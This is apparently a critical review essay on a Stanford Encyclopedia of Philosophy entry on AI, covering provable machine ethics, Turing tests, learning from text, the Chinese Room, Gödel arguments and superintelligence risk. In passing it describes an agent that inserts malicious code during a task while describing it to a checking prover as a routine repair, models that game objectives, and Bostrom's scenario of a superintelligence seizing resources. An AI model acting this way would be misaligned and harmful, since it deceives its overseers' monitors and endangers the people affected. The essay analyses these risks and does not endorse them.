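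The cases differ on the fourth condition. In the switch case, the trolley would turn onto the side track and the two would survive even if the third person were not there, so his death is a side effect. In the push case, nothing would stop the trolley without him, so his death is a means of saving them. The program therefore approved throwing the switch and rejected the push.

Simulating the events with and without each action took about 3.1 seconds in all. Checking prohibition and intention took 0.57 seconds for both cases together, and the test for means took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 for the push. The total was a little over four seconds for two worlds of 39 and 38 formulas, far fewer than four million.

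The verdicts match what most people say about these cases, which is the paper's main argument for the doctrine. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord supplied much of the answer by writing in the obligation to save the two people, from which the program derived the agent's intention. They also concede that their formalisation cannot handle uncertainty, so it treats it as certain that the body will stop the trolley. In note 35 of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they cite work by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged robots and humans differently in such dilemmas. A rule that fits our judgements of people may therefore be the wrong one for robots.

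The formula for the condition on bad intentions is satisfied whenever nobody can prove that the agent has one, so an agent with an unrecorded bad intention passes. Two formulas also appear to be reversed in print. Read literally, the first condition rejects an action if the agent can prove that it is permitted, and the test for means keeps exactly the formulas it should remove. The program presumably follows the prose description rather than the printed formulas, since it gave the intended verdicts. But a theorem prover cannot catch such a mistake, because it has no access to the intended meaning.

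### Should anyone build moral machines this way?

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) argues that machine ethics cannot guarantee ethical behaviour and would not be enough even if engineers solved the technical problems. The four hospital codes illustrate the second point, because someone still has to choose the right one.

Bringsjord and colleagues had already conceded part of the first point. They wrote that their method is useless where people cannot formulate a code, and they urged AI researchers not to build robots for life-or-death situations that no clearly stated principles govern. This is a fair answer, but it limits the project to robots for well-regulated settings. Graff (2024) reaches a similar position in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*. Graff thinks machines are unlikely to have full moral competence, but that artificial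 moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the particular case matters less.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects in principle to building ethics into machines. On this view, an ethical dilemma is a problem for the particular person facing it, not just for anyone in a similar situation. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a care home cannot leave the decision to a machine, however good the machine is. Defenders can reply that a robot only needs to avoid doing what is forbidden and does not need a moral life of its own.

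Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, question why a safe machine should be called moral. They note that lawn mowers have guards and lifts have door sensors, and nobody thinks these machines need ethics. They also deny that machines will inevitably take on moral roles. Corti, for example, is an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and informs the human operator, who still makes the decision. They want commercial development of moral machines to stop until someone gives better reasons for it.

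The comparison with lawn mowers seems hasty. A blade is dangerous in much the same way every time, whereas withholding a painkiller may be cruel or may save a life, depending on the patient. A robot that handles such cases needs rules for telling them apart, whether or not we call those rules ethics. The point about Corti is harder to answer. Most of the examples in this literature begin with a robot already alone in charge, and the 2006 paper simply assumes that robots will inevitably reach that position.

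### Principles in plain English

Bringsjord and colleagues wrote in 2006 that for the foreseeable future machines would be "unable to work directly with natural language", so one could not just give a robot Isaac Asimov's three laws and tell it to obey them. Developers now do something very similar. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a long document in ordinary English, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks for good judgement, but also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, also in English, sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict.

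Such documents shape a model through training. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers better fits the same principles, and further training rewards the kind of answer it prefers. The developers do not translate the principles into logical formulas or prove that the model follows them.

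Bringsjord and Govindarajulu allow for a machine that receives its moral code by reading, but they do not discuss training a machine on the code. Their bibliography runs to 2017 but includes no work on learning human values from behaviour or feedback. It also omits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues described how learning systems go wrong, for example by finding a way to score well without doing the task. The entry was refereed early, which may explain part of the gap.

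A model trained on principles may state one correctly and still break it, a weakness that logicists would recognise. Suppose a developer gives an agent a hacking exercise, and the agent submits malicious code to a stranger's software project. Asked separately whether such an attack would be harmful, the same model might well say yes. Nothing in its training guarantees that it will apply that answer in the middle of a task.

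The 2006 blueprint was meant to close this gap between stating a principle and acting on it by having a robot do nothing unless it could prove its action was permissible. One could try to combine the two approaches by having a language model translate each situation and planned action into formulas, which a prover would check against a moral code. The prover would then block any action that the formulas correctly described as an attack.

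It would not block malicious code that the model described as a routine repair. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord raised this problem in 2017, writing that asking an opaque system for its intentions means relying on its honesty. In their example, two self-driving cars each hit a dog to spare a person, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, and nobody can tell them apart from outside. Mathematicians can audit the formal statement of a theorem once and then rely on it, but an agent would need a new translation for every action, and the system under suspicion would do the translating.

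## What the entry says machines cannot do, and what it says about the future

In 2018 Bringsjord and Govindarajulu did not expect machines to be able to hold a conversation in plain English, understand the rules of a game written in it, or learn from a book any time soon. These claims can be tested against later systems because they concern what engineers could build. Test scores would not settle the entry's remarks on consciousness and Gödel's theorem, which are philosophical.

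### Descartes against Turing

In 1637 René Descartes named two signs that would always give away a machine built to look like a person. It could never reply sensibly to everything people said to it, even if it could utter words. It would also fail at some tasks, even if it did others better than we do, because, he argued, reason is a "universal instrument" while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each task. Turing thought that machines would eventually converse well enough to pass for human. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu judge that Descartes is "certainly carrying the day".

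Bringsjord and Govindarajulu set a strict standard for Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a woman and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge does no better than chance at telling which is which. They write that Turing expected a machine to pass by 2000, but he predicted only that by about then an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. According to *Who are you?* (2026), that figure was never part of the test itself. Rapaport notes that in 1952 Turing put the date when a machine would pass at least a century away.

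In a 2023 online game with more than 1.5 million players, people who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it only 60% of the time. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a harder version that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used next, in which each judge chats with a person and a machine at once. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular sort of person, and reported in 2025 that judges took it for the human in 73% of games. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying", and this is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of intelligence.

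Machines may do better in short Turing tests than in long ones. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, failed a three-player test with no time limit. But in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report that ChatGPT 5.2 passed a test in Finnish, also with no time limit. They had expected it to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Thirty-six people each questioned the model and another participant, in games of 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and those who judged by language were wrong more often than right.

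The games were long, but judges asked only about five questions each. The sample is also small. Judges were right 17 times out of 33, which is compatible with a true success rate from about a third to about two thirds, so Finns may still have some ability to spot the machine.

In note 8 of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that Descartes' test is harder than Turing's. A machine could pass Turing's by luck, with stored passages that happened to fit the questions, whereas Descartes' requires the ability to answer anything. This concern hardly applies to language models, which compose their answers as they go. One of the entry's examples of a question beyond Watson is roughly this: you have four foos and five bars, and you get three bazes that happen to be foos, so how many foos do you have? Chatbots now answer this easily (seven), and Turing was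 closer to the truth than Descartes about machine conversation.

Descartes' point about all-purpose reason has held up longer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests something close to it. They gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, data analysis and video animation, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. One system doing professional work in such different fields is what Descartes thought impossible. But the model still fails at more than half the projects, and all of them are computer work, so the index leaves out much of what people do.

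### Games and reading

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu played down AlphaGo's victory at Go because neither AlphaGo nor Watson could read the rules in plain English and write a program that plays the game. They knew of research in which a machine receives the rules of an unfamiliar game just before playing it, but those rules are in a formal language. They wrote that machines were still far from understanding even a simple English description.

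Their statement about AlphaGo and Watson remains true, but other systems have since done what those two could not. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the English rules of ten games and records of sample play. The model wrote code that listed the legal moves, worked out the effect of each and recognised the end of the game. A standard search program, which the researchers supplied, then used this code to choose moves. In nine of the ten games, the combination did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The researchers had invented four of the games themselves, so the model could not have remembered code for those.

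The entry's boldest technical claim is that function-based machine learning cannot model learning by reading, "at least for the foreseeable future". The machine learning of the time was function-based, which means that a system given pairs such as (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) learned the rule that links them, in this case n². Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call reading one of the high mountains that AI must climb, because most of what people know is in text.

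Yet language models learn from text in just this way, by predicting the next word, as PsyPost explains. The sentence "Helsinki is the capital of Finland" supplies several training pairs, such as the input "Helsinki is the" with the output "capital", and "Helsinki is the capital of" with "Finland". More than one word could usually follow, so the model learns a function that maps the text so far to a probability for every possible next word. Training raises the probability of the word that came next. Nobody has to label anything, and a large library yields an enormous number of pairs. To predict well across all of it, a model has to absorb much of what the books convey, because grammar alone doesn't favor "Finland" over "France".

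In note 23, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe GloVe, a 2014 system that learns from raw text to assign each word a list of numbers. The difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" is about the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". They were more struck by the system's limits. GloVe treated "paris" and "Paris" as quite different words, and correcting such a mistake required lengthy retraining, whereas one can simply tell a person. One can now tell a chatbot too, although it may not retain the correction after the conversation ends.

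Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also propose a test of whether someone has learned by reading. The reader's knowledge must have grown "in the right way", and the reader must be able to show it, for instance by answering and justifying exam questions. Chatbots can meet the second condition. Bringsjord would probably deny that they meet the first, judging by a paper he published with colleagues in 2018, before chatbots of this kind existed. *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* answers no, on the grounds that really learning a function means understanding its definition and being able to prove its values correct, as well as producing them. A chatbot can now write out a proof that its values for n² are correct, so the disagreement is about whether it understands what it writes.

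### Drivers, mail carriers and mathematicians

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu are confident that AI will produce artificial animals, and that these will take over jobs that do not depend on the qualities that make someone a person. Their main example is commercial drivers, and they also list cleaners, mail carriers, clerical workers, surgeons and pilots.

The forecast about drivers is coming true. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. But California barred the cars from freeways that month, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A human driver would have understood what the officers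 wanted. Driving may need more of the abilities that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu reserve for persons than they assumed.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also seem to have been wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. They expected the abilities most typical of persons to be the hardest to replicate, but machines learned to write essays and prove theorems before they learned to deliver the mail. At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, five veterans of the original workshop discussed whether human-level AI would arrive within fifty years. McCarthy and Minsky said yes. Trenchard Moore said no, adding that he might take the enterprise more seriously once his computer could discuss mathematical problems with him, which computers can now do. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu called the optimists' predictions risky and suggested that progress would be "much slower than what most expect".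 They were wrong about language and mathematics, and the fifty years do not end until 2056.

### Does the entry endorse the Chinese Room?

None of this evidence affects John Searle's argument against "Strong" AI, the project of building machines with all human mental powers, including consciousness. Searle imagines himself in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to send back. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. A computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

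Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe the rulebook in Searle's Chinese Room as a lookup table, which makes the thought experiment seem more far-fetched than it needs to be. A table covering every string of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have 10⁸⁰ rows, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Searle means his argument to apply to any program, including a language model.

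The LessWrong reader says the entry more or less endorses this argument, which is a fair description of its tone. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that Searle could deny that any of AI's success stories involves understanding and be "well within his philosophical rights". They also write that Searle "points out" that there can't be conscious machines because his argument is sound, where a neutral writer would have used "claims". They leave out the best-known objection, the systems reply, which holds that the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

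Bringsjord and Govindarajulu never say in their own voice, however, that Searle's argument succeeds. In their closing pages they write only that *if* it or one of its companions is sound, AI will not produce machines with the mental powers of persons. They also credit Rapaport with a formidable reply, that the right kind of syntax can amount to semantics. Roughly, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other things, and a system with internal symbols for those things can hold the relations inside itself. Rapaport also objects to Searle's view that only something with the causal powers of a brain can understand, because when asked which powers those are, Searle in effect answers that they are the ones that produce understanding.

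### No verdict on Gödel

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic fails to prove at least one true sentence. The standard example is a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". J. R. Lucas argued that our minds are not machines, because a machine is such a system and cannot prove its own G, while we can see that G is true.

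The usual reply is that we can see only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and nobody knows that a system as complicated as a human mind is consistent. In Roger Penrose's later version of the argument, a mathematician supposes that a sound system F captures every method of proof open to humans, and a contradiction follows. The argument still depends on the mathematician's confidence that those methods never lead to a falsehood.

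Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say that Lucas's argument has not proved compelling and that Penrose's first attempt fell short. They decline to give a verdict on Penrose's improved version because they consider it inappropriate to do so in an encyclopedia. This is a little coy, since one of the four treatments they recommend is Bringsjord and Hong Xiao's 2000 paper "A Refutation of Penrose's Gödelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence".

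Bringsjord and Govindarajulu mention a third critic, Hubert Dreyfus, who held that human expertise does not consist in manipulating explicit symbols and that AI would fail if it tried to build expertise that way. The success of neural networks makes Dreyfus look partly right about the older AI. For the same reason, his argument has little force against neural networks, which Rapaport thinks arguably do what Dreyfus thought computers could not.

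### Rapaport's case for success

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, Rapaport wrote his side of the planned debate with Bringsjord. He counts AI as successful to the extent that cognition turns out to be computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, so showing that something is not computable requires a proof, such as Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Nobody has produced a generally accepted proof that cognition is not computable. Rapaport concludes that there is no reason to believe AI will fail, except possibly with qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red.

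Much of this is persuasive. Rapaport is especially good on arguments that a task is impossible for machines because no known method meets the task's requirements. Such an argument also needs the premise that nobody will find another method. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu made a milder version of this mistake when they looked at the models of learning in a 2009 textbook and ruled out function-based reading for the foreseeable future.

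But Rapaport asks his opponents for a proof they may be unable to give. He argues elsewhere in the draft that cognition is an informal notion, so no mathematical proof can show that it is not computable, at least until someone makes part of it precise. If he is right, the absence of a proof is very weak evidence that cognition is computable. His conclusion is also compatible with AI failing for a reason nobody has discovered yet.

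### The argument for a Singularity

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu take the main argument for the Singularity from the mathematician I. J. Good, as revised by the philosopher David Chalmers:

1. Humans will create AI that equals human intelligence.
2. If there is such AI, it will create AI⁺, which is more intelligent than humans.
3. If there is AI⁺, it will create AI⁺⁺, or superintelligence.
4. Therefore there will be AI⁺⁺.

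They say that the argument appears to be valid and decline to assess the premises. The argument is valid up to line 4, but they also equate line 4 with the Singularity, which does not follow. They define the Singularity as rapid, but the premises set no limit on how long each step takes. The premises could all be true even if each step took 500 years. Chalmers's own version includes time limits and allows for what he calls defeaters, such as disasters or a decision to stop.

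Bringsjord and Govindarajulu offer one mathematical objection, which is that a computing machine at one level cannot create a machine at a higher level. Their example is a linear-bounded automaton, which cannot create a Turing machine. A linear-bounded automaton is a Turing machine whose memory can grow only in proportion to its input, so it cannot solve some problems that an unrestricted Turing machine can.

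The premises do not require such a jump. AI⁺ needs only to perform better than its maker, and machines of the same class differ enormously in performance. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, and both were ordinary programs on ordinary computers. Every real computer has limited memory, and a superintelligent one would too. Even the example is doubtful, because the instructions for a Turing machine are a short text that a much simpler machine could print, though it could not carry out every computation they allow.

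Levels would matter if human minds could compute things no Turing machine can, a possibility Bringsjord and Govindarajulu raise elsewhere in the entry. In that case no ordinary program would fully equal human intelligence, and premise 1 would be false.

Premise 2 otherwise seems to be the weak point. A machine as intelligent as a human engineer could presumably improve AI, as human engineers do. But how far it would get depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder, and the premises do not settle this.

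### Joy, Bostrom and Searle on danger

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could give small groups the power to cause mass destruction. Joy borrowed part of his argument from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who argued that if machines do all the work, either people will come to depend on the machines' decisions or a small elite will control the machines and regard everyone else as unnecessary.

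Bringsjord and Govindarajulu call this reasoning amateurish. In note 44 they summarize it as the argument that we ought to forbid research in some area because it might produce a certain state of affairs, which might then lead to disaster. They reply that the inference is invalid and would justify banning anything, since a creative writer could always invent a path from the research to a catastrophe.

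This is a good answer to arguments from mere possibility, but not to an argument from probability. If there were good evidence that a project had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, and calling the scenario imaginative would not address that risk. A critic would have to dispute the 1% or argue that the project's benefits outweigh the risk. Disputing the figure is often reasonable, because estimates for events without precedent can be little more than guesses. But Bringsjord and Govindarajulu do not discuss the question of probability, even though the rational agent they describe earlier in the entry maximises *expected* utility and so could not ignore a small chance of an enormous loss.

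Bringsjord and Govindarajulu treat Nick Bostrom's argument more respectfully. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that the first superintelligent machine could shape the whole future and might well have goals quite unlike ours. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and humans are made of useful matter and depend on it, so we could quickly become extinct. The entry calls the arrival of superintelligence "clearly" the most vulnerable premise. That was a natural view in 2018, but after the progress since then, a critic might do better to question the premise about goals and ask why a machine that people train on human writing, and correct throughout its training, should end up with such alien goals.

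Searle dismissed Bostrom's worry on the grounds that a malicious machine would have to be conscious, and machines cannot be. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu firmly disagree. Most engineers are content to build systems that map what they perceive to actions, and whether such a system has real desires does not affect the outcome. A loss at chess to an unconscious machine is still a loss, and they argue that the same would hold in war. Their reply works even if the Chinese Room argument is sound. Bostrom's argument also does not depend on malice, since a machine that took our resources for some other purpose could kill us without wishing us harm.
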